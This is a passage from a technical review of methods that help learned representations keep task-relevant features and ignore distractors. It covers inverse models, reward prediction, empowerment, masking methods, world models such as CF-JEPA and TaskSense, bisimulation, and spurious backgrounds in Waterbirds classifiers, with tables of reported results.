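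| Training objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict next representation | 51% | 51% | 52% | 52% |
| Same, given the action | 51% | 51% | 52% | 52% |
| Same, with an inverse-model head | 67% | 67% | 52% | 52% |
| Same, with reward prediction | 100% | 51% | 52% | 100% |
| Reconstruct the image | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

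Only reward prediction kept the relevant bits and dropped the irrelevant ones. Reconstruction kept everything, as expected, since it has to reproduce the whole image. The 67% figures are averages of three runs, where one run recovered the bit perfectly and the other two stayed near chance.

An objective that predicts the future may drop a bit because it is random. To separate randomness from relevance, Pendharkar varied the probability that an uncontrollable bit repeats at the next step. At 0.5 the bit is a fresh coin flip each time, and at 1 it never changes between steps. The correct action always depends on the bit, so only its predictability varies. In a version with larger images, an encoder trained to predict its own next output kept the bit with 100% accuracy when the probability was 1, but only 61% when it was 0.5. An encoder trained on reconstruction kept it at every setting. The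 prediction objective therefore keeps features according to how predictable they are, regardless of whether the agent needs them.

But unpredictability can't be the full explanation. A forward model that receives the action has enough information to predict a controllable bit, yet the second row of the table shows 51% for those bits too. The encoder could have kept them without raising the loss, but the loss did not require it because the moving background already gave the representation plenty of predictable content.

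Nor was the representation too small. Widening it from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised the probe's accuracy on the uncontrollable, relevant bit only from 51% to 56%. With reward prediction, 16 numbers were enough for 100%. (Accuracy with reward prediction fell to 91% at 1,024, which Pendharkar attributes to too little training at that size.)

The encoder needed few reward labels to keep the bit. With labels on 2% of the 20,000 training transitions (400), the probe reached 77% accuracy, just above the study's 75% threshold for counting a feature as kept. A controller that relied on this probe would still be wrong almost a quarter of the time. With 5% labelled, accuracy was 100%. But this world is an easy case for reward prediction, because the bit determines the immediate reward. Rakelly's counterexample showed that an encoder can predict immediate rewards perfectly and still lose a feature that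 matters only later.

For inverse models, the result depended on how the actions were chosen. When an encoder was trained with an inverse model on random actions, a probe recovered the uncontrollable, relevant bit with 52% accuracy in the first world and 60% in a second one, where results varied widely between runs. Pendharkar then collected data with a policy that usually took the correct action but explored at random with 20% probability. The probe's accuracy rose to 100%, while its accuracy on an uncontrollable, irrelevant bit stayed at 51%. The relevant bit now helped to predict the action, just as a red light helps to predict braking. Expert demonstrations can therefore help an encoder retain a relevant feature that the agent can't control.

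### When the data-collecting policy reacts to noise

The same mechanism can preserve irrelevant features if the policy's actions depend on them. The theorem about AC-State excludes such policies, and Bastankhah and colleagues tested what happens when one of them collects the data.

One experiment used a two-dimensional maze with one coordinate of random noise added to the observations. Each action was a weighted sum of a movement towards a fixed goal and a push that depended on the noise. AC-State's multi-step inverse model was trained on data from policies that were 95%, 60% and 20% independent of the noise, and the experiment measured how much the representation varied with the noise and with the agent's position. At 95%, the representation encoded little of the noise. It encoded more at 60%, and more still at 20%.

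A simpler case shows why. An agent on a line moves one place left or right at each step, and every image also shows a random bit. On a share q of its steps the agent follows the bit, and otherwise it moves at random. After one step, the change in position reveals the action, so the bit adds nothing. After two steps, the agent is back where it started half the time, and its position then says nothing about the first action. The bit in the first image does, because it matches that action with probability (1 + q)/2. The lowest possible two-step losses, in bits, are:

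| Share of steps that follow the bit | Encoder keeps position | Encoder keeps position and bit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Keeping the bit barely reduces the encoder's loss at 5%, but can cut it by more than half at 80%. The theorems require long horizons to separate all the controllable states, but when the policy is biased, a longer horizon can also reward the encoder for keeping noise that a one-step loss would not reward it for keeping.

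The maze experiment was a severe test in one respect, because only the noise made the action vary at any given position. The inverse model therefore had nothing to learn besides the position and the noise. A policy with some independent randomness might have weakened the effect. Still, recorded data from people or trained policies will usually include some reactions to noise.

The remedy that Bastankhah and colleagues propose is to let the agent collect its own data while maximising empowerment, a measure of its influence over the future:

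empowerment = max I(Z; S⁺ | s₀)

Here s₀ is the starting state, Z is the skill (one of a set of behaviours) that the agent follows, and S⁺ is a later state. The maximum is over how often the agent uses each skill. An agent that can reliably reach four distinct places has an empowerment of at least two bits. Noise can't raise empowerment, because its later values don't depend on the skill. The paper proves that at least one optimal set of skills ignores the noise. Other optimal sets may react to it, so the guarantee holds only if the agent uses the simplest policies that achieve the same results.

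The representation comes from a network that infers the skill from the starting state and a later state. The researchers tested it in a maze, on a simulated four-legged robot and in a kitchen seen through a camera, all with added noise. Its variance was at least roughly 1,000 times greater when a relevant coordinate changed than when a noise coordinate did. They used no information penalty in these experiments. They also say that their comparison with AC-State concerns the assumptions each method needs, not performance.

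Empowerment would not help a model represent Pendharkar's bit, though. In this theory, an uncontrollable feature is relevant only if it affects what the agent's actions do, so a locked door is relevant but a traffic light that changes only the reward is not. The method also needs an agent that can act, so it can't repair a prerecorded dataset.

### Randomising actions to find what the agent controls

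A policy's actions can be correlated with a distractor in the data even if the policy doesn't use the distractor as an input. Suppose a vibration disturbs both a robot's motor commands and an unrelated sensor. The sensor reading then helps predict the actions, although neither affects the other. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, break this correlation by replacing the robot's actions with random ones.

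The method, interventional boundary discovery, records 80 runs with an ordinary probing policy and 80 with uniformly random actions. For each coordinate of the observation, it measures the average size of the changes over 1, 5 and 10 steps. It keeps a coordinate if this average differs between the two sets of runs by more than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of tests. The vibration affects the sensor equally in both sets, so the method discards the sensor. A later learning algorithm receives only the coordinates it keeps.

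To test this, Liu and colleagues added a hidden signal to three simulated control tasks. The signal could disturb the actions, drive 12 distractor coordinates, or do both. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of selected coordinates that are controllable with the share of controllable coordinates that the method found. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | No effect | Signal disturbs actions | Signal drives distractors | Both |
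|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-action test | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Multi-step inverse model | 0.870 | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.733 |
| Mutual information with actions | 0.919 | 0.724 | 0.919 | 0.403 |

The inverse model's score fell most when the hidden signal affected both actions and distractors, the only case where it links the two. The size of the fall varied by task. On average, the inverse model selected 8.4 of the 12 linked distractors for a walking robot but none for Reacher.

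The inverse model in this test was trained only on the probing policy's data, not on the random actions. It scored 0.872 when the signal drove the distractors but not the actions, so removing the signal's effect on the actions closed about two-thirds of the gap between 0.733 and 0.949. An inverse model trained on random actions might therefore gain much of the same benefit, as the theorem about AC-State would suggest.

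Selecting even a few wrong coordinates can sharply reduce an agent's return. In a version of Reacher with 6 real coordinates and 50 distractors, this time without the hidden signal, two of the six coordinates the inverse model chose were wrong. An agent trained on its selection earned an average return of 28, compared with 929 for the random-action test and 925 for an agent given exactly the right coordinates. An agent given all 56 earned 12. The random-action test matched the correct selection in 11 of 12 such settings. But selection isn't always necessary. A walking robot with 24 real coordinates and 50 distractors did at least as well with all 74 as with a selected subset.

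The method needs a robot that can safely act at random. Each coordinate must also keep the same meaning, such as a joint angle. Pixels don't, since a single pixel may show the cup in one image and the wall in the next, so Liu and colleagues suggest applying the method to the output of an encoder instead. They also found that their standard measure missed nearly all of the coordinates whose average level responded to actions but whose step-to-step changes did not. A second test on the average level found them all. The method is designed to keep only what the agent controls, so it would discard a traffic light.

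### When a stronger shortcut helped

The nearest equivalent of random actions for a classifier is balanced data, in which the spurious feature is unrelated to the label. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a task where balanced data was the worst choice for some networks.

Each input is a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the network must output whether their sum is odd or even. The shortcut is to check only whether the largest number is odd or even. For 3, 8, 2, 14 and 6, the shortcut gives the wrong answer because the sum, 33, is odd but the largest number, 14, is even. The researchers varied the share of training sequences on which the shortcut was right, then tested on 2,048 sequences where it was always wrong. A run counted as a success if the network answered all of these correctly at any of the regular checks during training.

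The networks were small transformers, which combine information from different positions in a sequence through components called attention heads. The table gives the share of 30 random seeds that succeeded:

| Network | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
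| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

The zeros in the table have different causes. When the shortcut was right 90% of the time, the one-layer, one-head networks got almost every test sequence wrong, so they were following the shortcut. With balanced data, the two-layer, two-head networks failed to learn the rule about the sum, and they never formed a strong shortcut either.

Chou and Hoang propose that a strong shortcut helps because it quickly fits most of the training examples. Those examples then produce small gradients, while the few that contradict the shortcut keep producing large ones. A network with a second layer can learn the correct rule from these large gradients.

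The size of the effect can be calculated. A network that relies only on a shortcut that is right 90% of the time minimises its loss by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 90%. Each example pulls on the output in proportion to the probability the network assigns to the wrong answer. This probability is 0.1 for an example that fits the shortcut and 0.9 for one that contradicts it, a ratio of 9. The measured ratio was 8.8 in the one-layer, one-head networks and 16.8 in the two-layer, two-head ones.

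But examples that fit the shortcut are also nine times as common, so at a ratio of 9 the total pulls cancel. A network can then keep using the shortcut indefinitely, as the one-layer networks did. The higher ratio in the two-layer networks could be a result of learning the correct rule as well as a cause of it. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational.

Another explanation is that the shortcut teaches part of the correct rule, since both require the network to work out whether a number is odd. When the shortcut was strongest, the attention heads of the two-layer, two-head networks already encoded oddness well, with a correlation of 0.80 out of a possible 0.87, compared with 0.29 when the data was balanced. If this explanation is right, the result may not extend to the cup and the wall, because recognising a brick wall is not part of recognising a cup.

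The benefit of imbalance did appear in other versions of the task. In one, the network had to output the remainder after dividing the sum by 3, and the shortcut used only the first number. No two-layer network succeeded when the shortcut was right a third of the time, which makes it uninformative. Of those with two heads, 93% succeeded when it was right 15% of the time and 90% when it was right half the time. The benefit of a second layer was less consistent. When the shortcut used the remainder of the largest number instead, the highest success rate was 50%, for networks with one layer and one head.

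With stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached a perfect score on the original task at the 90% setting, but 15 of them later returned to the shortcut. In an easier version that used only numbers below 11, all ten two-layer, two-head networks learned the correct rule with balanced data, so balance prevented learning only when the rule was hard enough.

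## Tests of control from images with moving backgrounds

An experimenter can check one by one which features an encoder keeps when the images contain only coloured dots. A video playing behind a simulated runner contains too many features to check this way, so most studies of such scenes report mainly how well the agent performs. Many use the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that includes a running cheetah, a two-legged walker and the Reacher arm. A perfect episode earns a return of 1,000. The images are more realistic than dots, but the return is less direct evidence about the representation, because a method can raise it without removing the background from the representation.

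### Masking the image before it reaches the encoder

InfoGating, the method that Tomar and colleagues introduced in 2023, can combine an inverse model with an information penalty on the image itself. A second network takes the image x and outputs a mask m(x), with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The encoder then receives a blend of the image and Gaussian noise ε:

x′ = m(x) × x + (1 − m(x)) × ε

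A pixel with a mask value of 1 passes unchanged, and one with a value of 0 becomes pure noise. Both networks train on the same objective:

loss = task loss on x′ + λ × (sum of the mask values)

The sum is the L1 norm of the mask, and penalising it tends to push many values to zero. The task loss can be any loss that trains a representation. In the main experiments it comes from a multi-step inverse model.

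A mask on the input limits what every layer receives, whereas a penalty on a late layer still allows the earlier layers to memorise the training images.

The sum of the mask values is only a rough measure of information. If a pixel and the noise are both Gaussian with equal variance, a mask value of 0.1 lets through less than 0.01 bits and a value of 0.9 about 3.2 bits. The higher value lets through more than 300 times as much information, but its penalty is only nine times larger. Neighbouring pixels also share much of their information, which the sum doesn't account for.

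Tomar and colleagues call this version cooperative, because both networks lower the same loss. In an adversarial version, the masking network trains to raise the encoder's loss while hiding as little of the image as possible:

mask loss = −(task loss on x′) − λ × (sum of the mask values)

The resulting masks tend to cover the runner's body, the part that reveals the action. A separate encoder then trains on the reversed mask, so it receives mostly the body. The cooperative and adversarial versions performed about equally well, with mean returns of 105.9 and 96.8 respectively.

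### How much the learned masks explain

The training data were recordings of the cheetah with videos playing behind it, at three levels of difficulty. The hardest level also changed the colour of the body and the zoom of the camera. After training an encoder, the researchers froze it and trained a small policy on its output to imitate the recorded actions. They then tested the policy without distractors. With recordings of an expert runner, the average returns over three seeds were:

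| Training of the encoder | Easy | Medium | Hard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse model alone | 42.6 | 29.5 | 2.0 | 24.7 |
| With random masks | 21.0 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 10.8 |
| With a variational bottleneck | 97.1 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 56.6 |
| With learned masks only | 119.4 | 18.4 | 10.5 | 49.4 |
| With learned masks, plus unmasked images | 176.2 | 97.0 | 44.8 | 106.0 |

The bottom row is the standard version of InfoGating, in which the encoder trains on both masked and unmasked images. Without the unmasked images, the mean return falls by more than half, to slightly below that of the variational bottleneck, so the masks alone don't explain the gain. Training on both kinds probably works as data augmentation, since the encoder has to support the same prediction with and without the background. It also makes the masking network unnecessary at test time, when the images look different from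 those the network was trained on.

The learned masks do matter, though, because replacing them with random masks gave poor results. Random masks did better than no masks only on recordings of a less skilled runner (a mean of 44.2 against 19.4). They did worse than no masks on the expert recordings, and slightly worse on a mixture of the two kinds (12.7 against 14.3). These results only partly support Tomar and colleagues' statement that random masks are better than none.

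Each return is only a rough estimate because it comes from three seeds. In a second comparison with the same set-up, the variational bottleneck had a mean of 64.9, compared with 56.6 in the first. Its return at the medium level was 86.2, compared with 38.9 in the first, which is close to InfoGating's 97.0. InfoGating gave no gain at the hard level with recordings of the less skilled runner, where it scored 3.0 and the inverse model alone scored 10.7.

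All these returns are also far below 1,000. A forward model trained without distractors reached only 173.6 under the same procedure. The experiment therefore compares weak policies, and a method that helps them might help strong policies less.

If the penalty strength λ is too large, the mask hides the whole image, and if it is too small, the mask hides nothing and the encoder does no better than with the inverse model alone.

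The choice of task loss matters at least as much. When the researchers trained the encoder to match two altered copies of the same image, the masks followed the runner's body closely in clean scenes, and the return was 208.0. With easy distractors, the same loss produced masks spread over the whole image and a return of 10.4. The background helps tell one image from another, so a mask that hid it would raise the loss. The return was 60.4 with a forward model and 176.2 with the inverse model. An information penalty removes only information that doesn't help lower the task loss, and the background helped least with the inverse model.

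InfoGating also helped when the task loss was not an inverse loss. In Q-learning, an agent learns to estimate the long-run reward of each action. Adding masks to DrQ, a form of Q-learning that randomly alters its training images, raised the mean return from 12.9 to 40.2, but at the hard level the return stayed near 5.

Another test used a simulated kitchen without added distractors, where a robot had to turn a knob or open a door among many other objects. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained image encoders on five demonstrations per task. With masks, average success over five tasks rose from 12.8% to 24.1% for one encoder and from 14.8% to 24.3% for another. Masks helped in all ten comparisons, but the standard deviations were often as large as the gains. The clearest case was a sliding door, where success with the first encoder rose from 37% to 62%. This test used no inverse model, so its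 results are evidence for the information penalty alone.

### A separate place for what the agent cannot control

CF-JEPA, which Byrd and colleagues published in 2026, deals with distractors by giving them their own part of the representation. The encoder outputs 192 numbers. The first 128, z^c, should describe what the agent controls, and the other 64, z^u, should describe everything else. Four losses train this division:

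- The forward loss predicts each part from its own past. The prediction of z^c also uses the action, and the prediction of z^u does not.
- The inverse loss reconstructs the action from two consecutive values of z^c.
- The adversarial loss trains a second head to reconstruct the action from z^u, but reverses the gradient that reaches the encoder. The head improves at finding the action while the encoder removes what the head relies on.
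- SIGReg spreads the representations out to prevent collapse, as in LeWM.

The planner uses only z^c. The table compares CF-JEPA with LeWM (forward loss and SIGReg) and SMWM (forward and inverse losses). The researchers trained and tested every model with the moving rectangles, as in the earlier Reacher comparison.

| Task | Rectangles | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 2 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
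| Pushing a T-shaped block | 2 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 64 | – | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Moving between two rooms | 2 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Moving between two rooms | 32 | – | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Moving a cube | 128 | – | 0.73 | 0.70 |

With two rectangles, the inverse loss was enough on every task except Reacher. Byrd and colleagues suggest that Reacher is harder because its thin arm fills little of the image. As the number of rectangles grew, SMWM's results began to vary widely between seeds. With 16 rectangles in the block task, its mean was 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.36, because some runs collapsed completely and others got only somewhat worse. CF-JEPA did not collapse in any configuration.

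The rectangles move at constant speed, so a forward model can predict them. A representation of the rectangles can therefore satisfy the forward loss, and if it also varies enough, SIGReg does not favor encoding the arm instead. CF-JEPA's inverse loss forces some information about the arm into z^c, but no loss forces information about the rectangles out.

The researchers trained a decoder to redraw Reacher images from each part of the representation. The arm was clear in images decoded from z^c, blurred in those from z^u, and missing in those from LeWM and SMWM. These results show that z^c keeps the arm, but because the test images contained no rectangles, they don't show how much z^c changes when a rectangle appears.

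It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from dividing the representation. Unlike SMWM, CF-JEPA has SIGReg and an adversarial loss as well as a divided representation. The comparison lacks a model with an inverse loss, SIGReg and an undivided representation. SMWM failed mainly by collapsing, which SIGReg counteracts, so this simpler model might have closed part of the gap.

### What the division costs, and why the cube task hides its benefit

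Without distractors, CF-JEPA succeeded in 61% of Reacher trials and 78% of block-task trials, compared with 86% and 96% for LeWM. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the inverse loss, because SMWM had similar results (66% and 83%). However, they copied the LeWM and SMWM figures from the original papers. Boylan and Hokamp (2026), in *No Gaussian Required*, retrained LeWM and measured 69% on Reacher, so the real gap on that task may be much smaller than 25 points.

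In the block task, CF-JEPA did better with two rectangles than without them (0.87 against 0.78). Byrd and colleagues suggest that this is because SIGReg requires both parts of the representation to vary. Without the rectangles, the agent can control everything in the scene, so information about the block may end up in z^u, where the planner cannot use it. The rectangles give z^u something else to represent. Probes partly support this explanation. With rectangles in the training images, z^c explained about 7 percentage points more of the variance in the block's angle and 10 points more in its position.

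CF-JEPA and SMWM performed almost equally well on the cube task, even with 128 rectangles. The controller in this task needs only the goal image, because an action specifies where the gripper should go and separate software computes the joint movements. A random policy succeeds in 48% of trials in Boylan and Hokamp's version of the task, so LeWM's 42% may be no better than chance.

Byrd and colleagues therefore added a task in which the robot holds a cube and moves its joints directly, so the planner has to infer the arm's position from the image. With 16 rectangles and a tolerance of six centimetres, success was 83% for CF-JEPA, 79% for SMWM and 55% for LeWM. With a tolerance of two centimetres, it fell to 35%, 22% and 21%. CF-JEPA's lead over SMWM thus grew from 4 to 13 points at the tighter tolerance, but its success rate there had a standard deviation of 12 points over three seeds.

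The method assumes that the uncontrollable part of the scene never affects the controllable part. Byrd and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when a person works next to the robot.

### An inverse loss that keeps a mask from hiding everything

A penalty on how much of an image a mask lets through is lowest when the mask hides the whole image. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) uses an inverse loss to prevent this. It starts from DreamerV3, a world model that learns its representation largely by reconstructing images, and divides each 64-by-64-pixel image into an 8-by-8 grid. A small network uses the model's internal state after the previous image to assign each cell a probability of attention. During training, the model draws a random mask from these probabilities and multiplies the image by it. The decoder then reconstructs only the masked image.

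Without further losses, lowering all the probabilities would reduce the penalty, which is 0.1 times the average probability, and make the masked image darker and easier to reconstruct. The reward might eventually correct this, but it is often delayed or rare. TaskSense therefore also predicts the action from the difference between the encoder's outputs for two consecutive images. This prediction gets worse if the mask hides the moving legs.

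Removing the inverse loss substantially reduced performance on both tasks tested. The mask shown for this case is diffuse and does not follow the legs, but it is not blank. This is stronger evidence that the inverse loss directs attention to the right place than that the mask would hide everything without it. Replacing the random masks with fixed probabilities also reduced performance considerably, so some of the benefit comes from training on many partial versions of each image.

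Each model in the main comparison was trained for 500,000 steps with five seeds. In the version with distractors, a new photograph appeared behind the agent at every step, during both training and testing.

| Task | TaskSense, clean | DreamerV3, clean | TaskSense, distractors | DreamerV3, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 865 | 849 | 140 | 125 |
| Cheetah Run | 755 | 885 | 402 | 267 |
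| Hopper Hop | 221 | 266 | 2 | 1 |
| Walker Stand | 977 | 977 | 972 | 966 |
| Walker Walk | 959 | 963 | 894 | 738 |
| Walker Run | 474 | 724 | 531 | 286 |
| Mean | 708 | 777 | 490 | 397 |

TaskSense had the higher return on every task with distractors, but the two running tasks and Walker Walk account for nearly all of the difference. Both models failed on Hopper Hop and mostly failed on Cartpole Swingup, where they had done well in clean scenes. Islam and Huber say that TaskSense matches DreamerV3 without distractors, but its return was about a third lower than DreamerV3's on Walker Run and about 15% lower on Cheetah Run. TaskSense also did better on Walker Run with distractors than without them, which is hard to explain unless results vary a lot between runs.

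Islam and Huber acknowledge that they assume the features that predict the agent's actions are the ones that matter for the task. This assumption is easy to satisfy in their locomotion tasks, because the reward depends mainly on how the agent moves its own body.

### When the inverse loss itself allows collapse

Boylan and Hokamp tested how reliably SMWM's inverse loss prevents collapse. Their version trained normally on most tasks. On Reacher, it succeeded in 68% of trials with one seed, but the encoder collapsed with the other two seeds, which had success rates of 11.5% and 13.5%.

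If the encoder collapses, the inverse loss equals the variance of the actions. This discourages collapse only if a better encoder can reduce the loss substantially. In these models, each action is a block of five small movements, and many different blocks leave the arm in nearly the same place, so even a good encoder may explain little of the variance. If it can explain only 10%, collapse raises the inverse loss only slightly while lowering the forward loss to zero.

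Boylan and Hokamp replace regression with a multiple-choice task. For each transition i, a head produces a guess âᵢ from two consecutive representations. The loss then compares this guess with all N actions in the training batch:

loss = −log [exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)], where sᵢⱼ = −‖âᵢ − aⱼ‖² / (τd)

Here aⱼ is the j-th recorded action in the batch, d is the number of components in an action, and τ, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near misses. With a collapsed encoder, the predicted action is the same for every transition, so each of the N candidates gets the same probability every time. Since each candidate is correct exactly once, the average loss cannot be lower than ln N, the loss from random guessing, which is about 4.6 nats for 100 candidates.

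With the contrastive loss, all three Reacher runs avoided collapse and succeeded in 64% to 70.5% of trials. Both forms of the loss used a single weight for all tasks, chosen on Reacher. Ivashkov and colleagues, who tuned the weight for each task, had reported 66% on Reacher with plain regression. Careful tuning may therefore also prevent collapse, and the advantage of the contrastive form may be that it needs less tuning.

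The new loss did not help with the orientation of the T-shaped block, which the inverse model of Ivashkov and colleagues had also captured poorly. A linear probe explained 51% of the variance in orientation, compared with 79% for LeWM, and success in the block task was 86.7%, compared with 93.2% for LeWM. The gap in success was larger on two puzzles with a grid of buttons. Pressing a button changes its appearance, but the change looks much the same whichever action caused it, so representing the buttons hardly helps to identify the action. On one puzzle, a probe of LeWM's representation recovered the buttons almost perfectly, while a probe of the inverse model's representation did no better than guessing. Success fell from 50% to 34% on this puzzle and from 52% to 26% on the other, with one seed each. The agent controls these buttons, so the method's neglect of uncontrollable features cannot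 explain the drop.

The result was the opposite in a scene with a drawer, a window, two buttons and a cube. The contrastive inverse loss led to 80% success, plain inverse regression to 75% and LeWM to 58%, barely above the 52% of a random policy. With the benchmark's official goals, which take much longer to reach, neither the contrastive model nor LeWM succeeded in any of 250 trials. None of these experiments had moving distractors, so they provide evidence about collapse and missing information but little evidence about resistance to irrelevant features.

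Earlier work on Atari games showed that how much an inverse loss helps depends on what else prevents collapse. In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) trained encoders to predict their own future output, then tested how well a linear probe could detect rewards. With BYOL, which compares the prediction with the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder, adding an inverse loss raised the probe's F1 score from 25.9 to 57.3. With Barlow Twins, which directly discourages different parts of the representation from repeating each other, it raised the score from 56.2 to 67.5. The gain was much larger with BYOL, where the encoder had partly collapsed without the inverse loss.

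### Inputs that are not images

An auxiliary loss can also make an agent worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) used an evolutionary algorithm to generate and test many candidate losses. Each loss measured the error in predicting some states, actions and rewards in a recording from others. The researchers then compared the average scores of candidates with and without a given pattern. In their results, "action inference" is the inverse model, and the "inverse dynamics" column refers to predicting an earlier state.

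When the agents received joint positions and speeds instead of images, candidates that included an inverse model scored 109 points lower on Cheetah Run, 32 lower on Hopper Hop and 105 lower on a task with a four-legged robot. With images, they scored 76 points lower on Cheetah Run, 3 higher on Reacher and 30 higher on Walker Walk. Cheetah Run is the only task in both groups, and these candidates scored lower on it with either type of input, so the type of input is only part of the explanation.

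These figures are also correlations. The candidates differed in many ways besides the inverse pattern, and each trained with only one seed. Reward prediction also correlated with lower scores on all three tasks without images, so the problem isn't specific to inverse models. One plausible reason is that a list of joint positions contains little irrelevant information for an auxiliary loss to remove, but the loss can still pull the encoder away from what the task needs. A well-chosen loss could still help, since the best one from a search on such inputs outperformed the baselines on 16 of 18 tasks.

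Lange, Krystiniak and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Efficiency with Auxiliary Tasks in Non-Visual Environments*, left the inverse model out of their comparison because it needs the next observation as an input. They trained the representation separately and fed it to an actor-critic agent, in which one network (the critic) scores the actions that another network (the actor) proposes. If the critic's score depends on the next observation, the gradient from the score to the actor has to pass through the environment, which usually isn't differentiable. This problem is specific to one design and isn't evidence about whether inverse losses harm agents in general. Among the auxiliary losses they tested, predicting the next observation worked better than predicting the reward, and both helped only in the more complex environments.

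### Using rewards to decide what is relevant

An inverse model has no way of knowing that a traffic light matters if the light affects only the reward. Bisimulation, an older approach, defines relevance through the reward itself. It places two observations close together if they lead to similar rewards now and later:

d(x₁, x₂) = c_R × (difference in reward) + c_T × (distance between the next states)

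The encoder is then trained to make distances between representations match d. Suppose c_R is 1, c_T is 0.9 and the environment is deterministic. If the rewards from two situations differ only once, by 1, in three steps' time, the distance between the situations is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Because d includes later differences in reward, it avoids the problem in Rakelly's counterexample to predicting only the immediate reward. A difference in wall colour, by contrast, adds nothing to the distance.

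*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proves that the exact bisimulation metric is zero between observations that differ only in exogenous noise. A practical variant that compares rewards under one policy has the same guarantee only if that policy ignores the noise, which is also a condition of the AC-State theorem. The approach also needs reward labels. If every reward in the data is the same, all distances are zero and the encoder can map every image to one point.

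In practice the metric has added little. Luo and colleagues compared five such methods with simpler ones across 370 combinations of task and noise, 140 of them with images. One bisimulation-type method did best on images, but an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and one that also predicts rewards and its own next representation were strong competitors. An encoder trained with the metric loss alone filtered out noise only marginally better. Much of the success of the best method on inputs without images came from two other components: predicting the next representation and normalising the features.

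*Contrastive World Models* (2026) also found that greyscale videos, which earlier studies had used as distractors, made the tasks hardly any harder. It used colour videos instead because they could be more challenging. Strong results in the earlier tests may therefore be due more to the easy backgrounds than to the methods.

Other approaches use rewards to divide the representation. Task Informed Abstractions (2021) trains two world models that together reconstruct the image, while an adversarial loss keeps information about the reward out of one of them. Denoised MDPs (2022) also separate relevant from irrelevant parts. Byrd and colleagues object that both methods still have to reconstruct the distractors. CF-JEPA avoids this and needs no rewards, but without rewards it can separate only what the agent controls from what it doesn't.

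### Changing the images instead of the objective

Data augmentation may achieve the same result without an extra loss. Every method that Tomar and colleagues tested used randomly cropped images, yet the plain inverse model and DrQ still did badly. Cropping moves the runner and the background together, so it never shows the same runner in front of a different background. Teoh and colleagues varied the background by pasting random textures behind a robot, and this worked well. Tomar and colleagues, Byrd and colleagues, and Islam and Huber did not compare their methods with this kind of augmentation, so their results leave open whether an auxiliary objective is better than replacing the background when a developer can replace it.

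Training with randomly replaced or added objects does not always make a model robust to distractors. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Models with Configurable Perception*, added up to eight moving objects that resembled the target, such as recoloured T-shaped blocks following paths from other recordings. They trained and tested LeWM and several related world models with the same number of distractors. With eight distractors, these models kept 42.0% of their original success rate on average, and for some of them, training with distractors made planning worse than training without. A block that moves like the target is much harder for a model to distinguish from it than a coloured rectangle at the edge of the image.

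Their own model, ConfigWM, receives a written task description that identifies the target, and it kept 83.8% of its success rate with eight distractors. Its encoder also had the advantage of being trained to predict, from each cluttered image, the representation of the same scene without the distractors. A developer can produce such pairs by pasting objects into recorded images, as Shen and colleagues did, but only after deciding which object is the target.

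## Tests on image classifiers with misleading backgrounds

When a classifier relies on the background, the fault may be in the encoder or in the head. In the example of cups and bowls, a new head could help only if the encoder had kept information about the object's shape. An auxiliary objective that changes the representation addresses a fault in the encoder, but it is unnecessary when the fault is in the head, because training a new head is enough and takes much less compute.

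A common test is Waterbirds, a dataset that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues made in 2019 by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. The network has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird. The mismatched images form two minority groups of 184 and 56 images.

Average accuracy can be high even when a classifier fails on such small groups, so researchers usually report worst-group accuracy. They sort the test images into the four combinations of bird type and background, compute the accuracy for each, and take the lowest. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of images like those in training, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

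Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way, by minimising the average training loss without an auxiliary objective. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its average accuracy was 98.1%, but its worst-group accuracy was 74.9%.

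To find out whether such networks learn to recognise the birds at all, they varied how often bird and background matched in training. They then tested each network on normal backgrounds and on plain grey ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Training images | Normal backgrounds | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
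| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched images correctly classified about 94% of the birds on a grey background. It had learned the birds' features, but a mismatched background often overrode them in its predictions.

Unfamiliar clutter can evidently lower worst-group accuracy too. The network in the last row, trained on birds against grey, could not learn any link between bird and background from those images, yet it did about as badly on normal backgrounds as the network trained with 95% matches.

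### Refitting only the head

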